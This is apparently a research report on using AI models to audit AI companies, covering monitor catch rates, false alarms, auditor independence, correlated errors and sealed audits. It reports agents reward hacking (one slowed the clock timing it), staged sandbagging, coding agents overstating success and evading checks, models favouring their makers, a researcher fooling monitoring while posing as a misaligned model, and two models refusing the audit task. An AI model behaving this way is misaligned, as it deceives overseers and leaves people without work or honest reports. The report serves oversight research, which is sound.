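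Most of the reward hacking occurred naturally. METR found 103 cases in which agents tried to get around a task's rules without anyone telling them to. There were no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so METR staged some by instructing a model to underperform and then using another model to remove mentions of the instruction from the first model's reasoning.

METR then asked various models to score the reviewed transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of misbehaviour. A transcript is flagged if it scores above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more real cases but also flags more harmless ones, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. METR set the false-alarm rate at 5%, which was about what its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that level, the best models caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

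A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with two of the original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). With the false alarm rate again at 5%, the strongest model caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

Reward hacking had become much easier to catch in a year, while sandbagging remained about as hard to catch as before. One plausible reason is that cheating leaves evidence in an agent's code, whereas deliberate underperformance may leave only a poor result. METR had already found that hiding the agents' reasoning from the reviewing model made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking. It suspected that detecting real sandbagging might require comparing an agent's results across many tasks, because any single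 transcript could look innocent. Reviewing a company's records probably involves a similar difficulty. A forged signature appears in a single document, but a reviewer might have to compare several years of a safety team's reports to notice that the team had quietly stopped looking for bad news.

Two further models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have complied with different instructions, but they kept METR's original wording to make the results comparable. OpenAI's filters had also interrupted the analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Records of misconduct can look much like requests for help with misconduct, and safeguards may not distinguish the two. An audit system should report records that a model refuses to examine as unread, because counting them as clean would miss any misconduct they contain.

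These percentages are only a rough guide to the models' reliability. With only about a hundred real cases of reward hacking, chance alone could shift a figure like 87% by six or seven points in either direction. Some of METR's transcripts have been public since October 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. The staged sandbagging is often obvious, and real sandbagging could be subtler. But METR spent little time improving its instructions to the reviewing models, and better instructions might have raised the scores.

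The reviewing models also made some strange mistakes. In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster instead slowed down the clock that timed it. OpenAI's o4-mini gave that transcript a score of 0 and stated that the agent had not interfered with any timers. A human auditor who read only this explanation would have been reassured.

Results could be much worse when someone is trying to defeat the checks. METR describes a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes. A model that has to do all its planning in the open would therefore find this far harder, but employees can plan in unrecorded conversations.

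All these tests used transcripts of AI agents. Emails, minutes and approval tickets are shorter and more ambiguous, and much of their meaning depends on what the writer and reader both already know. An agent's error rates on them could be higher or lower, so an auditor should not assume the transcript figures apply.

### Rare problems and false alarms

A catch rate of 80% with 5% false alarms sounds good. How useful it is depends mostly on how common the problem is.

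Suppose a company has 100,000 records and 100 of them contain evidence of a serious problem. The auditor catches 80 of these. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless records, or 5%.

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 63 points to a bad record. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need roughly 850 hours, or five months of full-time work, to check them all. Another 20 bad records are never flagged, so nobody checks them.

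If 10,000 of the records were bad, the same auditor would raise 8,000 true flags and 4,500 false ones, so nearly two in three of its flags would be correct. Its error rates are the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the ratio of harmless records to bad ones. The problems that most worry people about AI companies, such as a concealed safety incident, are likely to be rare.

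A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms, but the auditor would also miss more of the real problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be only about 100 false flags. METR found significant room for improvement where people can tolerate only a few false alarms. It also found that models rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, so moving the cut-off from 5 to 8 would change very little.

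### Reviewing in two stages

A better remedy is to review the records twice. First, a model that is cheap to run reads every record and flags anything that might be a problem. Then a stronger, slower model with more context checks only the flagged records, and people read those it flags again.

Suppose the second pass in the example keeps 90% of the real problems and 5% of the harmless records it receives. That leaves 72 of the 80 true flags and about 250 of the 4,995 false ones. People then have about 322 records to read, which takes a week and a half, and more than one in five is a real problem.

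This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the two passes make mistakes independently. The 4,995 harmless records that the first pass flagged are the ones that look most like problems, and a similar model may well flag them again. The second pass could instead check each flag against a different kind of record. For example, it could search the access logs to see whether an employee did what a message seems to describe.

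A second stage also can't recover anything the first stage missed. In this case it misses eight more, raising the total from 20 to 28. The only way to find these misses is to have people read a sample of the unflagged records. This work is tedious and mostly turns up nothing, so it is easy to cut from the budget.

### Anthropic's search for biological misuse

In 2026 Anthropic used a two-stage review on a far larger body of records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure that led to the review. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that supplied them did not screen them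 well enough to keep out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. The filters' log therefore showed no alarms from the contractor platforms, just as it would have if the platforms had been perfectly safe. An auditor could have found the gap by listing every source of traffic to the models and checking that each one appeared in the log. An AI agent could run that check every day very cheaply, but someone would first have to think to ask for it.

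Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written in those eleven months, across about 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations about topics with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

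No team of people could have read 133 million exchanges, so the scan is a good example of what AI auditors make possible. It also raised very few false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced more than six million flags, but the scan produced 1,197, fewer than one for every 100,000 exchanges. It must have been very selective, and selective scans tend to miss more. The Next Web doesn't report a miss rate, so little can be inferred from the 1,197 flags about how many dangerous conversations the scan missed.

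Staff set most of the flags aside because of where the conversations came from. That is sensible if the people doing the exercises were trustworthy, but Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a role in these exercises would have provided the access. The exercises produced 378 flagged transcripts. If staff drew their sample of 30 from that group and ten of the 378 were malicious, they would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Reading all 378 would have taken a few days.

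Despite the scan's result, Anthropic wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". This caution seems right, because the scan searched for one kind of harm in one place, after people already knew that something had gone wrong there.

### What the error rates allow

AI auditors are already good enough to estimate how common a problem is, as long as it isn't very rare. They can miss some cases and wrongly flag others, and if the auditor knows both rates it can correct for them:

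> true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example with 10,000 bad records, the auditor flags 12.5% of all records. Subtracting 5% and dividing by 75% gives 10%, the correct share of bad records. If the real false-alarm rate were 4.9% or 5.1%, the estimate would still be between 9.8% and 10.2%.

The formula also gives the correct answer when there are only 100 bad records, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate then throws the estimate far off. If the real rate is 5.1%, the estimate rises from 100 to about 230, and if it is 4.9%, the estimate falls below zero. When problems are rare, people therefore have to check a sample of the flags before trusting the total.

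*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang 2026), published by Transluce, estimates how often AI agents misbehaved in 8,600 sessions in which people used them to write software. Severe cases of overstating success and of evading checks each appeared in around 2% of sessions, or about 170. A classifier that wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless sessions would add another 84, so the false-alarm rate matters even here. An AI company's board could use the same approach to estimate what share of the company's safety tickets close without an answer, or whether late approvals are becoming more frequent. For comparisons over time, errors matter less if the error rate stays about the same from month to month.

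AI auditors are also useful for finding leads, which only have to be worth following up. A person checks each lead before anyone acts on it, so false alarms take time to check but do not end up in the report. The auditors may miss some cases, but a human team reading a few hundred records would have missed nearly all of those too. The OpenAI investigation worked best when agents found a small number of telling passages in a vast amount of text and people read those passages themselves. It was weaker where the investigators had to rely on an agent's summary.

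With these error rates, an AI auditor cannot certify that a company has no problem. Hall and Thompson reach the same view about the models they tested, which they consider extremely useful for measuring how common bad behaviour is but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Adding human checks helps less than one might expect. If people read 1,000 of the 94,925 unflagged records in the example, there is only about a 19% chance that they see any of the 20 bad ones. If they find none, the usual statistical rule lets them conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below three divided by the sample size, which still allows for about 285 bad records among those unflagged.

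Finding no evidence of misconduct is more reassuring when the misconduct would have left several traces. An auditor that catches 80% of incriminating records has a 20% chance of missing a single email. If there is also a ticket and an access log, and the auditor's errors on the three are independent, the chance of missing all of them is less than 1%. A company that ignored its safety rules for a year would probably have left hundreds of traces, so finding none would be good evidence that this did not happen. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence against a single decision that two executives made by phone and mentioned once in writing.

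## Can an AI auditor be independent of the company it audits?

An accurate AI auditor helps outsiders only if its findings reach them. An auditor that depends on the company for money or access may leave findings out of its report. One that runs on the company's own model may miss the same problems that the company's systems miss, even if everyone involved is honest.

Two problems can limit an AI auditor's independence, and they have different remedies. The first is a lack of *principal independence*, which means the party that controls and pays the auditor is not fully independent of the auditee. Changing the contract can improve this. No contract can remove the effects of the second problem, *shared components*, which are the model family, training data, tools and hosting that the auditor has in common with the auditee's systems.

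### How companies capture their auditors

An overseer is *captured* when it comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees, which can happen without bribery. If a company chooses its own auditor every year, firms known for leniency will tend to win the work, and strict firms will lose clients or become less strict.

An evaluator that charges nothing can face similar pressure if it works by invitation, as METR acknowledged after its OpenAI investigation. Free computing credits like the ones METR used there can make an evaluator more dependent on the company, because one that could not afford to buy the computing time itself would have to do a much smaller investigation if the company stopped providing it.

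Evaluators and AI companies also recruit from the same small group of experts, so an assessor may be reviewing a former colleague's work or hoping to work for the company later.

The people who choose an AI agent's model, write its instructions and pass on its findings have careers to protect, even though the agent does not. They can also easily change its behaviour. In the earlier example of a model that staff used before approval, an agent told to report only confirmed breaches would not mention that nobody could find the board notice. A human team might object to such an instruction, or tell someone about it later, but an agent would probably follow it.

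### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to reduce capture comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

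These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors probably never took them. Auditors reported that 93% of readings for particulates, a type of air pollution, were within the legal limit, and 73% were just below it. When engineers from independent colleges measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

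The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

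Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this false reporting by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, which suggests that the incentives made the difference rather than the honesty of particular firms. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

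The results also give a rough idea of how much a hired auditor discloses. At plants under the old system, the engineers found that about 44% of readings were over the limit, while the auditors reported only about 16%, so the auditors disclosed at most about 35% of the violations. Under the new rules, the equivalent figure was about 86%.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but that comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, re-checks alone would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

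Arrangements at AI companies share some features with the old system in Gujarat. OpenAI, for instance, made agreements with its own assessors and approves the staff Transluce sends. One difference is that Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to a regulator that barely read them, while the assessors at AI companies publish under their own names and could lose their reputations if they missed something serious.

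### Which remedies carry over to software

Software makes it easier to shop for a lenient auditor. A factory had to find a lenient firm, but an AI company could run twenty versions of an auditor on its own records overnight and choose the one that found the fewest problems. The company might do this without meaning to cheat. Staff who think their work is fine will see a strict auditor's flags as false alarms and may reject that version as inaccurate.

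Someone outside the company should choose the model and its instructions before anyone sees the results, and the audit report should disclose how many times the auditor ran. Assigning auditors at random could also work, but it needs a pool of capable auditors, and excluding every auditor that runs on the audited company's own model family could leave very few.

Central payment applies more directly to AI auditors. A levy on AI companies could fund the evaluators' staff and computing time. The fee would have to cover the real cost of the audit, as it did in the experiment. An underpaid AI auditor would still produce a report, but it might use a weaker model or read each record only once.

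Re-checks would cost less than in Gujarat, where the engineers typically arrived ten days after the auditor and had to take new samples. A second auditor can read the same company records as the first, unless someone has altered them. But the second auditor must be able to notice what the first one missed, and running the same model again may repeat the error. The second auditor also has no instrument for measuring whether a safety committee took a warning seriously, while the engineers had a physical quantity to measure.

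The firm running the agent would receive an accuracy bonus, and could respond by choosing a better model or writing better instructions. The firm should lose money for false alarms as well as misses, or it could earn the bonus by flagging everything. It might also learn which kinds of records the re-checkers usually look at and take less care with the rest.

### When both checkers miss the same fault

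Even if a regulator appoints, pays and instructs an AI auditor, the auditor may miss the same problems as the company's own systems. AI companies increasingly use their models to check their own work, as Anthropic did when Claude Sonnet 5 searched its contractors' conversations for biological misuse. An outside auditor using a similar Claude model might also overlook any conversations that Sonnet 5 missed. This would be a *common-cause miss*, a fault that two checkers overlook for the same reason.

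Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula to show how much this matters:

> Pr[both miss] = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

Here pA is the chance that the company's checks miss a fault, pB is the chance that the auditor misses it, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults.

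Suppose there are 1,000 faults, and the company's checks and the auditor each miss 20% of them. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same 40 faults (4%), so the auditor finds 160 of the 200 that the company missed. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, the share missed by both rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 120 faults, and the auditor finds only 80 of the 200.

The auditor misses 20% of all faults in both cases, so testing it on its own would give the same score and wouldn't show that it had become half as useful to this company.

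A related formula gives the number of independent opinions that a group of similar auditors is worth:

> effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine auditors with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.5, or two, independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand auditors are equivalent to slightly less than two.

An auditor's independence from the company's model matters most for honest mistakes. If two executives agree to hide a test result, the company has not overlooked anything, so that independence helps only if the executives used the model to conceal the result. In such cases, it matters more whether the auditor reports what it finds.

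### Three grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. They call what an auditor and an auditee share the "substrate".

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the auditee | How far the evidence resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people or system under review | Same model version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
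| 1 | Another team in the same organization | A different version, with some tools, safeguards or hosting in common | Logs that the provider could change |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee hires and pays | A different model family, developer and tools | Signed logs that an outsider has witnessed |
| 3 | Someone appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable access | No AI components, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat | Records from sealed hardware that can prove which program ran |

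An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An auditor that a regulator appoints scores 3 for control, but if it runs the company's model on the company's own account of events, the audit scores 0 overall. The same rule would count against METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of agents that were partly running on that model.

Using the lowest grade instead of an average prevents a high score on one scale from making up for a zero on another. This matters because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one safeguard. A controlled auditor will approve any report, altered records can support any conclusion, and if the auditor and the organization it audits share a blind spot, both will miss the fault.

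Audits with the same lowest grade can still differ widely. In the calculations by Ghanem and Al-Bander, one grade 1 audit catches at least 51.6% of every type of fault they consider, while another misses some types entirely. Readers should therefore see all three scores. The grades also rank audits on different things, and nobody has shown that a 2 for control is worth as much as a 2 for evidence.

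The paper models an ordinary internal audit of an AI agent that checks invoices. The audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. In the model, the team finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see.

This figure is based on assumptions, not measurements. Suppose the invoice agent misses 100 faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a common cause, so the second agent catches about ten of the 100. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, or about six of those ten. Other plausible values for these two assumptions give figures from 2.0% to 15.7%, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against using them to predict how real systems will perform.

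The model also implies that changing the auditor's components helps more than changing who employs it. An outside firm using the auditee's model family catches 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding, while an internal team with different components and tamper-resistant records catches 51.6%.

That comparison depends on how often each kind of auditor reports what it finds. In the model, the rate is 90% for a firm that the auditee pays, whereas Gujarat's auditors disclosed at most about 35% of violations. At 35%, the figure for an outside firm with different components and excellent evidence would fall from 77% to about 30%, while the figure for one appointed by a regulator would stay at 86%. AI companies differ from textile factories, so 35% isn't a forecast either, but it is a reason to doubt that a company can make its auditor independent simply by buying a different AI model.

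### How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured correlated errors in several settings, though not yet in audits of company records. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers.

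Sharing a developer increased this agreement by only about two percentage points, and by about seven in a larger set of 349 models. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. An auditor that switches to another leading developer's model may therefore keep many of the same blind spots. Some of the agreement could come from tempting wrong answers that people might choose too.

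Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to about 5.8 independent votes on this task.

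A majority vote of the panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%, and all nine would have been expected to be wrong on less than one of the 1,000 items. They were all wrong on 51. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so a report that several models "all found no problem" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

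People disagreed about many of the items in this test, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Company messages are often ambiguous too, which makes the result more relevant to audits. But the result may overstate the correlation on simple checks, such as comparing two dates.

Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At the models' average of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

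Engineers who build safety equipment from different types of electronics expect common causes to account for about 0.5% to 5% of failures. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate up to 46% for a panel like Kohli's, if each model misses 10% of faults. They explain that this is only an upper limit because the same correlation between pairs of models could arise either from some faults that every model misses or from faults that vary gradually in difficulty. With nine reviewers, about 4.6% of faults would escape everyone in the first case but only 0.9% in the second. Data on pairs cannot distinguish these cases, so it is still unclear how much a large panel would help.

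### Whether models favour their own family

A model might also rate work by models from its own family too highly. The evidence for this is mixed, and the effects are mostly smaller than those of shared errors.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families (models published for anyone to run) choose between pairs of answers. Although no model judged its own answers, judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for which answers people preferred.

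Familiarity seems to explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. If a company's staff use its model to write their reports, an auditor from the same family might rate those reports as unusually convincing.

Hiding who wrote something may not do much to reduce an AI judge's bias toward its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges of medical answers all ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and that removing the names eliminated only about 8% of the bias. Even a version of Alibaba's Qwen whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements showed this bias.

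However, *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of leading models being more lenient towards their own families when grading responses for child-safety failures. The task may explain the difference, because deciding whether a response breaks a stated rule depends less on taste than deciding which of two answers is better. If so, an AI auditor would be less prone to this bias when checking whether an approval came late than when rating how well a company managed its risks.

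Models can be much too lenient about actions they have just taken. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a new session or as a follow-up in the session where the action took place. In one test, reviewing in the same session made a model five times more likely to approve code that it had written after reading malicious instructions hidden in its files. Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself cause the bias, and the bias was much weaker for other models' work. An auditor should therefore start in a new session, and a company should not count an agent's review of its own work as an audit.

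*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI models favour the companies that made them. The study gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favourable the responses were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own company than to others. The study found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

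The difference was about 15% of the full scale for xAI, 8% for DeepSeek, 5% for Anthropic and 4% for OpenAI. These are averages over many answers, and most readers wouldn't notice a shift of 4% or 5% in a single report. But a small change in tone might still turn a "medium" audit finding into a "low" one. A model could disclose the conflict of interest in its report, but that wouldn't correct the rating.

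The newest models from these four companies showed the least bias. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting that they are being tested. The judge models did not favor their makers' models when they weren't told which model had written a response. Hiding the company's name might therefore reduce this kind of bias, but that would be hard to do in an audit because a few pages of internal messages would usually be enough to identify the company.

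### Choosing a different auditor

There are several ways to avoid using the audited company's own model, but each reduces capability or secrecy, or creates a new conflict of interest.

| Auditor | Capability | Secrecy | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival company's model | Can match the auditee's | A competitor may host the records | The rival could benefit from a damaging report |
| An open-weight model | Usually lower | Can run on machines the auditor or auditee controls | Its maker may compete with the auditee but need not see anything |
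| A government-run model | Depends on which model the government can get | The state sees trade secrets | No commercial stake, but possibly a political one |
| A mixed panel | Limited by shared errors | More parties may see the records | Opposing biases may partly cancel |
| People repeating the checks | Good on judgement, but able to cover very little | People can leak, or change jobs | Depends on who employs them |

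A rival's model could make a good auditor because it can be just as capable and has no reason to favor the auditee. But few companies would send their internal messages to a competitor's servers, and rivals might be lenient with each other if each expected to audit the other next year. Results from Kim and colleagues also suggest that changing developers removes only a small part of the shared error. The change is probably still worth making. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an auditor from a different family and developer catches 51% of the faults the auditee missed, compared with 10% for the same model version, though these figures again depend on assumptions.

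An open-weight model avoids most of the secrecy problem, because an auditor can run it on an isolated machine. The auditor can also keep the exact version and use it again next year, whatever its maker decides. The main drawback is that it is usually less capable. It may also be unclear whether it was trained on another model's outputs. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, according to a news story that Finke and Casper used. If an open-weight model learned from the auditee's model, it may have inherited some of its blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander would give an AI auditor a score of at most 1 for shared components if its developer does not disclose where the model came from.

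A government could appoint and pay the auditor and give it a legal right to see records, which would greatly improve principal independence. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) draws on nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the evaluations most critical to safety, partly because the information is sensitive. It estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for this. But unless the government trained its own model, it would have to use one from an AI company, possibly the auditee, so the problem of shared components would remain.

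A mixed panel works better if people review anything that any model flags, rather than only what a majority flags. In a majority vote, one model that notices a problem can be outvoted by several that don't. If one flag is enough, adding a second auditor can only reduce the misses. Two auditors that each miss 20% of problems, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 12%. This also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless records, together they could flag up to 10%, or nearly 10,000 false flags in a set of 100,000 mostly harmless records.

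People who repeat a check share no AI components with the company being audited, although they may still find the same cases difficult. They can't reread everything, so they should concentrate on the few findings that the conclusion depends on. Some checks need only a short program, such as one that compares the date of an approval with the date staff first used a model. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same answer, but that answer could be wrong if the company's system supplied an incomplete log.

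The companies that most need auditing also build the most capable auditors. But a weaker auditor from elsewhere can be more useful if it misses fewer of the same faults as the company's own checks. Suppose those checks miss 20% of faults. A strong auditor from the same model family also misses 20%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.8 with the company's. A weaker auditor from elsewhere misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.3. The strong auditor finds only 16% of the faults the company missed, while the weaker one finds about 31%. If its correlation stayed at 0.3, the weaker auditor would have to miss about 54% of all faults before it lost this advantage.

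These numbers are invented, and for some work they would greatly overstate how well the weaker auditor performs. An auditor doesn't need the best model to notice that a late approval broke a rule, but it might need one to find subtle sabotage in training code. A model that can't follow the code will miss the sabotage, however independent it is. For that kind of work, the auditor may have to use the auditee's model or a close rival's and have people check a sample of its results by hand.

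## How can an AI auditor see confidential records without leaking them?

An AI auditor has to read records that the company has good reasons to keep private. An audit that looks for deception needs source code, training methods, reports of security weaknesses and staff messages. A rival could copy the training methods, a thief could use the security reports to steal a model, and someone suing the company could search the messages for damaging remarks.

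AI companies still limit outsiders' access to the internal computations of their models, and fear of leaks is one of the main reasons they give. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* states that model providers refuse this access because it might expose trade secrets, but OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire shows that they no longer always refuse.

An AI auditor might ease the conflict between oversight and confidentiality because people can erase its memory, whereas a human inspector who promises not to repeat a secret still remembers it. The AI could read all the records, answer one question that both sides had agreed on, and then keep nothing.

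### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), and lets the auditor retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the code, documents, training data and internal test results related to the model.

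An audit of a company depends mostly on outside-the-box access, which means access to information beyond the model itself, such as internal records. A model's weights don't show, for example, whether the company's executives read the safety report.

Brundage and colleagues describe what an auditor would typically see at each of their four assurance levels, and what it could still miss.

| Level | Company records the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
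|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Written statements, an organization chart, limited information about one system | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Decision records, safety cases, past incidents, samples of training logs, records of computing use | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 | Any system, process or decision, with continuous access to messages about safety and security | Deception that involves tampered monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties |
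| AAL-4 | Full access for several audit teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor could leak much more at AAL-3 than at AAL-2, because it moves from samples to a continuous view of internal messages. Brundage and colleagues write that even AAL-2 requires investment in ways to protect companies' intellectual property.

### Where the idea came from

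*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *structured transparency* for arrangements that let people use information for an agreed purpose without enabling other uses. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it.

Three obstacles make it hard to show an auditor a company's confidential records without leaking them. First, anyone who receives a copy of some information can usually do what they like with it. Second, it is hard to share one fact without sharing others. A driver's licence that proves someone's age also shows their address, and an auditor who needs the date of an approval may have to read the whole email thread. Third, an overseer who sees everything on the public's behalf becomes one more party who could misuse it.

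Cryptography can reduce the risk of leaks by computing on data that stay encrypted. But someone has to write the task as a precise calculation, which is hardly possible for a question like "did anyone ignore this warning?" Computing on encrypted data is also very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes to produce a single token with a small language model.

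In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model as the trusted go-between. For example, two people who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth would agree on a model, a prompt and a rule that the model can output only "first" or "second". The model must keep no memory of what it read, and information must flow only along the agreed routes. Shumailov and colleagues accept that this gives a weaker guarantee than cryptography, because it relies on how a model behaves rather than on a mathematical proof.

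Inventors face a similar problem when they sell a secret. They have to show it to the buyer, who then no longer needs to pay for it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents on sealed hardware inspect the invention and settle the price, which would work like an "ironclad NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement that nobody can break). *Conditional Recall* (2025) cautions that people cannot prove they have forgotten something, and that software might also keep a hidden copy unless technology prevents it. An AI auditor can therefore be trusted to forget confidential records only if the machine it runs on prevents such copies.

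### A sealed audit, step by step

Suppose a company has agreed to keep every training run below 10 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. A regulator wants to know whether any run in the last quarter exceeded the limit. The logs needed to check this also contain details of what the company is building and how.

1. **Agree on the program.** The two sides settle on the model, the exact question, the records it will read and the answers it may give. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, both parties sign such a plan, and any change to its scope needs new signatures from both. That protocol is for AI companies that monitor their customers' chats, but a regulator and a company could use the same method.
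2. **Start it on sealed hardware.** The program runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read or alter.
3. **Prove what is running.** The processor computes a *hash* of the program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It adds a random number that the regulator has just chosen, and signs both with a secret key built into the hardware. This signed statement is an *attestation*. The regulator and the company can each check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on, and the random number shows that the statement is new. The company then sends its logs in encrypted form, and only the sealed program can decrypt them.
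4. **Filter the output.** A simple separate program lets out only "yes", "no" or "unsure". If the model writes a paragraph about the company's methods, the filter blocks it.
5. **Wipe the memory.** The program shuts down and the hardware erases what it held.

The AI auditor runs in a sealed environment. The attestation proves that the agreed program ran, but not that the program was well designed. For example, if the plan doesn't specify whether a run that stops and restarts counts as one run or two, the auditor may give a misleading answer even though the attestation is valid.

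### What researchers have built

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a version that tests models. The company loads its encrypted model into the sealed environment and the auditor loads its encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The environment runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

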